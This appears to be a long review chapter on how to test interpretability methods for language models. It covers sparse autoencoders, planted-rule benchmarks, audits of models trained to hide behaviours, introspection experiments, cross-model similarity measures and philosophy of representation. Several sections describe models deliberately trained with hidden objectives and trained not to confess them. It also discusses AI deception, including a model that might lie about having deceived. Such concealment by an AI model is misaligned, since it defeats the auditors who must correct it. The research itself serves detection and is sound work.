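In 2022 Kevin Wang and others worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, does indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the patching experiments. By their account, the model detects which name in the sentence is repeated, suppresses attention to that name in the attention heads that produce the answer, and copies the other name.

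Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this account to build a dictionary against which they could judge SAEs. It has entries for three attributes: the name the model should give, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations on sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. For example,

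$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{a} \mid \text{answer is Mary}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{a})$$

To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's direction and added Anna's. They compared the model's next word with its next word after patching in the real activation from a sentence about Anna. Then they tried to make the same changes by removing one SAE entry and adding another.

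The simplest SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs came close to it when Makelov and colleagues trained them on sentences of this kind and chose the best entries for each edit, ignoring what the entries seemed to mean. SAEs trained on general web text did worse, as did an SAE whose directions stayed at their random starting values. This test therefore distinguishes learned directions from random ones, unlike some of the tests Korznikov and colleagues tried.

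The test also guards against the giraffe problem. An SAE with about 100,000 entries could have a separate entry for every combination of the two names and their order. Swapping one such entry for another would produce the right answer even though the SAE had not separated the attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured how much of the activation each edit replaced.

The "known" answer is a result of interpretability research, based largely on interventions, and describes the model only approximately. If it is wrong, an SAE that describes the model correctly could score badly. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they imposed the three attributes, though they tried others and found none that worked better.

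### Models trained to follow a hidden rule

For larger models, researchers can plant a behaviour through training and see whether others can find it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information called fields. Each copy followed a randomly generated rule that used one to four of the fields.

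Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try to work out the rule behind a model's decisions. The agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and a second AI model then used the proposed rule to predict 90 more. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to describe a false rule and some to give no explanation. Without this variation, a tool might seem to reveal a rule that anyone could have learned by asking the model.

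Asking the model to explain its decisions worked best when the explanations were truthful. Without explanations, the agent predicted 75.0% of decisions correctly from the ten examples alone. Relevance patching, which traces an answer back through the network to estimate how much each field contributed, raised this to 79.7%. With a tool based on SAEs, accuracy was 74.9%. In a separate test, relevance patching scores distinguished fields that mattered from fields that didn't with an AUROC above 0.79, while SAE scores did no better than guessing. The SAEs came from a public collection made before these rules were planted, so they may have had no features that matched the rules.

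We can turn these results into a likelihood ratio. For rules with three fields and no explanation, the agent's F1 score for naming the right fields was 0.679 with relevance patching. If we assume for simplicity that it always named three fields, precision and recall are equal, so the hit rate is 0.679. The agent would then have named an average of 3 × 0.321 = 0.963 wrong fields out of the seven that the rule ignored, so the false positive rate is 0.963/7, or 0.138. The likelihood ratio is 0.679/0.138, or about 4.9.

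Now suppose that a researcher studies a new model and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the claim that its decisions depend on whether the user is authorized. If the agent names that field, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.23. The same calculation for the other tools gives:

| What the agent had | Hit rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 0.68 | 0.14 | 4.9 | 0.55 |
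| Ten decisions and SAE features | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| Ten decisions only | 0.45 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 0.32 |

The gap between the last two rows is within the margin of error. The researcher also shouldn't multiply the ratios, because all three agents saw the same ten decisions. The result is about which inputs affect the model's answer. Zhong and colleagues know the rule each model follows but not how its activations store the rule, so their test cannot measure error rates for a unit claim.

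### Audits for hidden behaviour

Real audits are harder because nobody tells the auditor what kind of thing to look for. In an audit game run by Marks and others (2025), three of four teams found the objective trained into a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

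With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue many different pieces of text, without examining the model's internals. SAEs helped little overall, but with them the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation alone. Two tools that used only text found it in 15 of 16.

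These success rates are hit rates, which do not penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often the agent "finds" hostility to regulation in models that don't have it. False positives are a real danger because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

### Concepts with a place set aside for them

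Another approach is to decide where a model will keep its concepts before training it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a model of 8 billion parameters. They compiled a list of over 33,000 concepts, trained a program to label text with them, and labelled more than a trillion tokens. Just before the model's output, they added a layer in which each concept has its own direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, together with an "unknown" part, **u**, for whatever the list leaves out. In simplified form, the model's score for a possible next word y is

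$$\ell_y = \sum_i c_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_y) + \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{w}_y$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of concept i and $\mathbf{w}_y$ is the model's output direction for that word. Anyone can read off exactly how much a concept contributed. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

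A researcher could use such a model to test SAEs by training one on this layer without using the list, then counting how many of the 33,000 directions it recovered. The design determines where each direction is and how it affects the output, but not what it represents. If the labelling program marks every spy novel as deceptive, the "deception" direction will probably track spy novels too. The unknown part might also carry information about deception. Nor does the design determine how the earlier layers work.

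### From planted structure to learned structure

A likelihood ratio of 4.9 from Pando applies to a new model only if the tool works about as well on that model. Suppose the researcher thinks there is an even chance that it does, and that otherwise the agent will name three of the ten fields at random. The chance that the agent names a given field is then 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.49 if the field matters and 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.22 if it does not. The ratio falls to about 2.2, and the updated probability that a named field matters falls from 0.55 to 0.36.

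*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on networks built with Tracr may not generalize to naturally trained ones. People who design test models also tend to build in the structure their methods look for. For example, *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests its theory on synthetic features that are sparse, independent and combined by addition, so the data satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly. This is a sensible way to check the mathematics, but it cannot show that language models satisfy the same assumptions.

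The usual reply is that an easy test is still informative when a method fails it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if SAEs cannot recover features that are directions, they are unlikely to work on language models, where features may not be directions. Zhong and colleagues say much the same about Pando. The argument is persuasive only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters, but training a behaviour into a model can make the model harder to interpret.

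*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found such damage in 80 of the Pando models. On a test of conversation, the models scored 85.7% as well as the original Gemma. The researchers then planted the same rules with a gentler training method that compares preferred and rejected answers. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more an agent's success tended to improve with the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into the words they would predict. Zhong and colleagues' finding that the logit lens gave no reliable help may therefore be partly a result of how they trained their models. The evidence is only correlational, but in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which had installed three harmless quirks using several training methods, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

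Training can also make a planted behaviour too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more spread out. In their audits, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped with the first group, but on models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

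A better reply is to vary the planted structure and see which conclusions still hold. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how crowded, correlated and deeply nested their features were, the design that was best at finding features stayed ahead overall, and matching pursuit stayed ahead at copying activations. Other results were fragile, such as the correlation between an SAE's spurious correlation removal score and its true quality, which ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the synthetic model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs generally fail to recover all the planted features unless those features are extremely sparse. Nobody knows how sparse a language model's features are, so a recovery rate measured at one level of sparsity is weak evidence of the rate to expect in a language model.

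Designers can also check that a planted system behaves like a real one, but this check can become circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the realism of their synthetic data partly on the grounds that the SAE design that does best on it also does well on SAEBench. Chanin then used the same data to argue that some SAEBench scores are worthless. Two other results keep the argument from being circular. The synthetic data also reproduces the finding that SAEs do worse than ordinary probes, and the two rejected scores also failed on Gemma, where no planted features were involved.

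All these variations assume that features are directions, so they measure how often an SAE finds the wrong features in data that do contain such features. Measuring the false positive rate for the unit claim also requires testing how often an SAE reports convincing features in networks that work in another way, for instance by storing quantities as positions on a curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved structures to their benchmark, but expect it to be hard to say what a correct SAE answer would be.

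To test her search for the deception feature, a researcher could use several methods to train deceptive models, and use the same methods on harmless material to train an equal number of honest ones. She would run the search on all of them without knowing which were deceptive, then calculate a likelihood ratio for each training method. If even the lowest ratio was well above 1, she would have some reason to trust the search on a model that had learned to deceive in ordinary training. If the ratios ranged from 1 to 20, she would first have to find out which of her models the new one resembled.

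## Agreement between methods, between models and with a model's own reports

If the researcher cannot tell which of her test models a new model resembles, she has no error rate to rely on. Researchers then often argue from agreement instead. Two methods may find the same direction, two models may arrange the same texts in similar ways, or a model's description of its own state may match what researchers measured. Such agreement adds little evidence if both results could come from the same mistake, as happened when two kinds of microscope both showed mesosomes.

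### When a probe, a steering vector and an SAE agree

Suppose the researcher looks for deception in three ways. She trains a probe on deceptive and honest texts, computes a steering vector from the same texts and picks an SAE entry labelled "deception". The three directions turn out to be close together.

The probe and the steering vector would probably have agreed anyway. In *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of methods for detecting and steering concepts, both methods learn a single direction for a concept that researchers name in advance. If the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best direction for a probe is

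$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_D - \boldsymbol{\mu}_H)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_D$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_H$ are the average activations on deceptive and honest texts and Σ describes the spread. The steering vector is just $\boldsymbol{\mu}_D - \boldsymbol{\mu}_H$. If the spread is the same in every direction, the two directions are identical. If the averages differ by (2, 1) and the variance is 1 for the first neuron and 4 for the second, the probe's direction is (2, 0.25), which still has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the steering vector. The formulas would agree about as well if she had sorted the texts by coin toss, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

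The SAE is more independent, because nobody labels its training data, but the researcher still has to choose an entry. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, lets users describe a concept in words and then searches the labels of SAE entries for it. If the researcher instead picks whichever of 70,000 entries lies closest to her probe, that choice explains at least part of the agreement between the entry and the probe.

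| What the methods share | Probe and steering vector | SAE entry | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from one layer of one model | Yes | Yes | Repeat the search in other layers and models |
| The assumption that concepts are directions | Yes | Yes | Add a method that does not assume it |
| The deceptive and honest texts | Yes | Only if she uses them to choose the entry | Use texts by other authors |
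| The researcher's labels | Yes | Only if she uses them to choose the entry | Shuffle the labels and measure the agreement again |

*Line of Sight* (2025) measured how well SAE entries match steering vectors for differences between classes of photograph, in a model that handles both images and text. Fewer than 100 SAE entries could rebuild such a vector well, while random vectors were much harder to rebuild. A version made from 20 entries steered the model about as well as the original. The entries with positive weights were active on images of the class the vector added, and those with negative weights were active on images of the class it removed.

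This is real agreement, but random vectors are a weak control. The SAE had learned to rebuild this model's activations, so it should rebuild a steering vector made from activations more easily than a random one, whatever the classes are. The difference between two arbitrary groups of photographs would be a fairer comparison. The result also gives little support to the unit claim, since one steering vector corresponded to 20 or more entries.

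Perpendicular directions can also steer a model toward the same behaviour. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found over 800 perpendicular steering vectors in 2024 that all made a model write code. If the model had one true direction for writing code, its squared cosine similarities with 800 perpendicular vectors could add up to at most 1, so a typical similarity could be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Most of the vectors would then be almost perpendicular to the true direction. Successful steering along one direction is therefore weaker evidence of what the model represents when many other directions produce the same behaviour.

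Methods can also give different results for the same entry. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared SAEs of several designs on models of several sizes and found a gap between how interpretable their entries are and how useful those entries are for steering. So if a researcher reports that her deception entry has a convincing label and also steers the model, the entry has passed two different tests, which is stronger evidence than the match between her probe and her steering vector.

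### How researchers compare two networks

Agreement between models avoids some of these shared assumptions, since a quirk of one model's training should not appear in another. Researchers compare how the two models arrange the same inputs. They cannot compare activations position by position, because the two lists of activations may differ in length and a position in one model need not correspond to any position in the other.

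One common measure uses nearest neighbours. For each of n texts, researchers find the k texts with the most similar activations in model A, $N_A(i)$, and in model B, $N_B(i)$, and calculate the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

With 1,000 texts and k = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses this kind of measure. It also describes model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and test whether the combination works.

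Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement. For each model, researchers subtract the average activation and make a table of the products between every pair of texts' activations. If the tables are K and L, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

which is 1 if the tables have the same pattern.

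In 2024, Huh and others used similarities like these to propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if they differ in architecture or training data, or if one handles images and the other text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

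### Convergence after correcting the scores

Gröger and others challenged part of this evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They showed that scores can rise with model size and the number of layers compared, even if the models are no more alike, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains.

Size can have this effect on CKA. If the activations for n texts were unrelated random numbers in d dimensions, the score would be about d/(d + n), because each text's product with itself is large in both tables. With 1,000 texts, two unrelated networks would score 0.80 if they had 4,096 dimensions and 0.89 if they had 8,192. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the inflation is usually smaller. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With two 32-layer models,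 they have 1,024 chances to find a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by randomly re-pairing the texts between the two models and checking how far the real score exceeded the scores from the shuffled pairs. After the correction, CKA and two other measures that compare the whole arrangement of texts largely stopped rising with model size, but neighbour overlap still rose. As models got larger, their representations became more similar in which texts were close to each other, but not in the distances between them. For example, if one model places three texts at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, each text has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

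*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) shows that the rise in CKA can disappear because of how researchers correct the best score over many layers. It concludes that whether the whole arrangement converges is still an open question. The evidence for growing agreement about neighbours is stronger, because that finding has survived the correction.

### Shared training data and shared architecture

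Two models can resemble each other because both have learned how the world works, but also because they have similar architectures and overlapping training data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. Some of the 0.864 may be the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, so it is not clear that training makes models less alike. But the 0.612 is no evidence that training made them more alike, since untrained models scored higher. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, which is odd if similarity reflects a shared understanding of the world.

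*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts related by topic reliably clustered together in three of the four models studied, while synonyms that did not look alike reliably clustered in only one. Words on the same topic often occur in the same texts, so this pattern fits shared statistics about word use in the training data better than a shared understanding of meaning, though the paper says its data cannot settle the question.

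To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to compare pairs of models that share only their architecture, only their data, or neither. They would also need to test untrained copies of each model as a control. Agreement that reflects the world should persist in the pairs that share neither. Such pairs are hard to find, because even a model trained on photographs has learned from scenes that people chose to photograph. A more practical test would be to edit a body of text so that every liar in it wears a hat, train several models on it, and train others on the original. If the models trained on the edited text all associated hats with lying, their agreement would have come from the text.

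Even perfect similarity would not support the unit claim, because rotating the activations leaves CKA and neighbour overlap, like a probe's accuracy, unchanged. Two models could arrange deceptive and honest texts identically while dividing their processing into different units. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that models may come to share a statistical model of their observations without recovering the structure of the world behind them.

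### Planting a concept and asking about it

Language models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts, so they can produce such descriptions whatever is happening inside them. This is a problem for relying on a model's own reports, which otherwise seem more promising because the researcher does not have to compare one set of activations with another. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted a concept in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models to test their reports against a known answer.

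Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words, such as "dust", by recording the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added one of these vectors to the activations while the model processed the question and wrote its answer. The answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

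Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect a thought. Base models, which had not been trained further to act as assistants, succeeded no more often than they raised false alarms.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a correct report is at least 0.2/0.03, or about 6.7, times as probable with an injection as without one. If someone starts with a probability of 0.2 that a concept is present, a report raises it to at least 0.63. A denial lowers it only to about 0.17, because the model misses most injections. Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best, so the 20% detection rate is probably somewhat inflated.

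### Whether steering just makes the model say the word

Lindsey objects that a model can correctly report what it is thinking about without registering anything about its own state before it produces the word. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model to output "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model starts with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation makes "love" the next word.

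This is why Lindsey required the model to claim a detection before naming the concept. A push towards "dust" does not by itself produce a "yes". The vectors also did not increase the model's rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", which is evidence against their making it more likely to agree with anything. The model might still have claimed a detection because that let it talk about dust, so Lindsey changed the prompt to let a model that detected nothing talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

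*Latent Introspection* (2026) goes further by removing the steering before asking the question, so any effect must come from what the model stored while processing the earlier text. By default, there was almost no effect. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access such stored states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false positives. It was therefore about 50 times as likely to say "yes" after an injection as without one. This prompt was one of six versions tested, but the difference is too large to explain by choosing the best of six. In another version, which included a poetic document, injections made a "yes" less likely. The results suggest that the ability is real but depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

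These results support the claim that the model detects an injection better than the claim that it can name the injected concept. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which had to be much stronger to have any effect, and the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave had no discernible pattern. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect that something is unusual and then often make up what it is. So a "yes" is some evidence that the model registers a disturbance, but the name that follows could still result from the injection pushing the model toward that word.

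### The small part of a vector that drives reports

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for the directions that dispose a model to say particular words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, they introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages the effect of a small change in an activation on the model's final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

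Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer ℓ for word t, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation for the same word or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it reflects a general readiness to say something rather than the context of one conversation. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call the sparse sums of these directions the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

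When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". These results are less impressive than they sound because the researchers had found the directions by their effects on the model's words. They acknowledge that some relationship was therefore to be expected.

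They then made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a vector's variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to swap one concept for another. The J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

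This also measures how well two methods agree. If a part holds 6.5% of a vector's squared length, its cosine similarity with the whole vector is about √0.065, or 0.25. Someone who subtracts averages to find a "soccer direction" gets a vector that is mostly irrelevant to whether the model reports soccer. The irrelevant part may have other effects, such as helping the model write fluently about soccer, so the two methods don't necessarily conflict. But if researchers called both results a "soccer feature", readers would not know how different they were.

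The best evidence that these directions do more than make the model say particular words is that changing them also changes answers that don't contain those words. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which the model read a Spanish passage and researchers swapped its "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then answered "Bonjour" when asked for the language's word for "hello", and "Franc" when asked for the currency used before the euro. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

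Perhaps the directions for "French" and "Franc" overlap, so that adding one also adds some of the other. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers this explanation in the same collection for a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the France and Paris directions merely overlapped, swapping the country should be no better at changing the answer than swapping the capital. But swapping the country worked better in the layers where the J-space is active. Nanda's team replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts in that model.

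Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space directions influence many parts of the model, and took this as a sign of a shared workspace. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors doubt this inference, because a method that selects directions for their effect on output will tend to find influential ones, even if each affects the model in a different way.

### When a self-report counts as evidence

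In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied where models' statements about themselves come from. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2, an open model, but never in the Pile, a 383-billion-token collection used to train older models. The finished 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Answers that change this much with the prompt are poor evidence about the model's state, whether they deny or claim consciousness.

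Šekrst proposes that a self-report should count as evidence only if it stays the same when someone rephrases the question and if "I" in the report refers to the system producing it. Šekrst adds two conditions for models trained to use the language of such reports. Researchers must identify the reported state by something other than its tendency to produce such reports, and changing that state while the prompt stays the same must change the report. Otherwise, the model could work out the expected answer from a change in the prompt.

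An experiment by Kim and others does not meet the requirement to identify the state independently. They subtracted activations on answers that denied consciousness from activations on answers that claimed it, and added the resulting direction to a model, which changed the model's claims about itself. But as Šekrst points out, they had built the direction from the reports it was supposed to explain, so the result shows only that a disposition to make a claim leads to the claim. A researcher who built a deception direction from a model's confessions and then used it to produce confessions would have the same problem.

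Lindsey's vectors pass this part of the test because they come from prompts like "Tell me about dust" rather than from reports of detecting a thought. Šekrst accepts the experiment as a genuine, if unreliable, example of a report that depends on an independently identified state. Šekrst also accepts the swaps by Gurnee and colleagues, but this is more debatable because they identified the soccer direction by its tendency to make the model say "soccer", and the report was a single word of that kind. The change from "Peseta" to "Franc" better fits the condition that the state be identified independently of the report.

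### The combination nearest to independence

The most independent of these kinds of agreement is between a direction that researchers found in ordinary text and a model's own report. The researchers inject the direction into the model without changing the prompt, and the model reports, yes or no, whether something is present. A probe and a steering vector can agree because they were made from the same texts and labels, and two models can agree because they were trained on the same data. In Lindsey's experiment, the model cannot see the researcher's label for the direction, so a mistake in the label could not produce the detection. Trials without an injection measure how often the model would have said "yes" anyway.

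However, a "yes" alone does not show which concept is present, since random vectors sometimes produce one too. If the model also names the correct concept, out of thousands of possible words, the match is no more likely to be a coincidence than Skaer's matching pattern of dots. But the prompt "Tell me about dust" contains the word "dust", so the vector and the report could match on the word rather than the concept. Researchers could avoid this by making vectors from texts that do not contain the word. In one of Lindsey's examples, a vector for text in capital letters led Opus 4.1 to report something related to loudness or shouting. Lindsey picked this example and several others for illustration, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

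To apply this to the deception feature, the researcher could compute a direction from stories in which characters mislead each other but no one mentions lying or deceit. She would inject it into a model at a strength she had already set using other concepts, then ask the model whether it detected anything and, if so, what someone with that thought might do next. If the model answered "deception", the injection might simply have made that word more likely. An answer about hiding evidence would be harder to explain that way. She would include trials with random directions and trials without an injection, and repeat the experiment on a model from another developer, as Nanda did with Qwen.

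Success would show that the model's reports depend on the direction when someone inserts it, but not that the direction is one of the model's own parts, since most of a vector can be irrelevant to the report it causes. It also would not show that the model could report deception that arose without any intervention. To test that, she would need a model that already deceives in some situations. She would have to remove the direction during a deceptive answer and see whether a truthful report of the deception disappeared. The experiment could not begin until the model had made such a report, and a model that deceives its users could also lie about having deceived them.

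## Whether a state that affects behaviour also represents something

Suppose the researcher patches a model that lies without any steering, and her controls confirm that its lying depends on the deception direction. She still has to show that the direction represents deception. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to show that a cause is also a representation, mostly when discussing electrons and brains.

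### Entity realism

Hacking, who described the two microscopes, also argued that people should believe in things they can use. His example was that physicists could change the electric charge on a very cold ball of the metal niobium by spraying it with electrons. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, quotes his conclusion, "if you can spray them, they are real". Philosophers call this view entity realism. Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, explains that it allows someone to believe in electrons while doubting that any theory of electrons is true.

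One of Hacking's examples was PEGGY II, an electron gun that physicists used in scattering experiments. Its builders relied on a few basic facts about electrons, which he called "home truths", and on a property of gallium arsenide discovered by chance in an unrelated experiment. He wrote in 1982 that PEGGY II would still work if physicists had to radically revise their theory of electrons. Priestley's phlogiston fails his test because nobody ever used it to produce an effect in something else.

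Critics such as Resnik and Psillos deny that anyone can know an entity apart from its theory. A physicist who says that the gun sprays electrons and not something else must believe that electrons have certain properties, and those beliefs are part of a theory. Musgrave compared entity realism to believing in hobgoblins without any beliefs about what hobgoblins are like or what they do. Sidzińska replies that the critics assume knowledge is an accurate picture of the world, whereas Hacking followed the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, who rejected that view.

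Egg, a more recent defender, offers a compromise. He distinguishes an entity's detectable properties, which scientists can measure with instruments, from its auxiliary properties, which they can attribute to it only through a theoretical model. Experiments can give scientists reason to believe in an entity if its detectable properties are enough to infer that it exists.

### The dispute about neural representations

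Thomson and Piccinini applied Hacking's approach to neuroscience in *Neural Representations Observed* (2018). They argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini accepts that representations began as unobserved posits in the nineteenth century, but says that neuroscientists have since developed techniques for measuring them.

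Thomson and Piccinini hold that a sensory signal in the brain represents something outside the body only if it carries information about that thing, a range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar external states, and the animal uses the signals to guide its behaviour.

Drayson thinks these conditions undermine the claim to have observed representations. A microelectrode can measure the voltage of a single neuron directly, but concluding that the neuron represents something because it meets the three conditions means applying a theory of representation. The conclusion might be right, but it is inferred rather than observed, which she compares to detecting rain by seeing puddles.

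Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, argues that mental representations are real because researchers can manipulate them. In the experiments he cites, researchers changed the position or size of objects and measured how people's arm movements or grip changed. He concludes that the researchers had manipulated the representations that control movement. Drayson objects that they had manipulated only the objects and inferred that the representations changed. In Hacking's example, which supports realism about electrons, physicists manipulated the electrons themselves by spraying them.

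An experiment that Thomson and Piccinini cite avoids this objection. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated clusters of rhesus monkey neurons that respond selectively to motion in one direction, and the monkeys made significantly more eye movements in that direction. Other researchers removed part of the brain area that is active when monkeys move their arms, and the monkeys became worse at grasping food in proportion to the amount removed. Drayson accepts that such experiments may justify realism about the neural properties involved.

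She denies that they justify realism about representations. Someone who doubts that brains represent anything can accept every measurement and say only that stimulating these neurons makes the eyes move left. The neurons might represent leftward motion or carry a command to look left, and either would fit the result. Salzman and colleagues described their finding as an influence on the monkeys' "perceptual judgements", and so already treated an eye movement as a report of what the monkey saw. In Egg's terms, the firing rate is a detectable property, and the content, leftward motion, is an auxiliary one.

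Drayson also has an objection about vehicles, the states that do the representing. Two bursts of neural firing are never exactly alike, so to say that the same representation occurred twice, a neuroscientist has to know which differences the brain ignores. Nanay himself holds that manipulation gives theory-free knowledge only of particular occurrences, whereas a representation that can occur many times is a type. Drayson concludes that representations are still theoretical posits, which experiments support only by supporting a theory that includes them. She doesn't deny that brains have representations.

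### Applying the dispute to AI models

Drayson limits her argument to organisms, so applying it to language models goes beyond what she claims. Her complaint about indirect manipulation has little force for language models, because researchers can change a model's internal state directly instead of changing the text and guessing what changed inside. For example, they can raise the score along one direction from 2 to 11, keep the scores along all perpendicular directions fixed, and repeat the run as often as they like.

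This access makes Hacking's test too easy to pass. Physicists had to learn how to spray electrons, but anyone can add any list of numbers to an activation, even a random one, and a large enough addition will usually change the output. If changing the output were enough to make a direction real, every direction would be real. Hacking's full criterion is stricter because it requires scientists to manipulate the entity in order to investigate something else. The deception feature would come closer to meeting it if researchers used the feature to make models lie on demand and then checked whether a separately built lie detector detected the lies. If the feature kept working on new questions, it would be a dependable tool, unlike a random direction.

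But something can reliably cause an effect without representing it. Alcohol makes many people talkative without representing conversation. Drayson's objection about content therefore applies to language models unchanged. Her objection about vehicles also applies, and it resembles the doubt about the unit claim. The researcher can define the direction exactly, but the definition doesn't show that the model treats a score of 11 as the same state in a spy novel and in a tax return.

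### Criteria for representation

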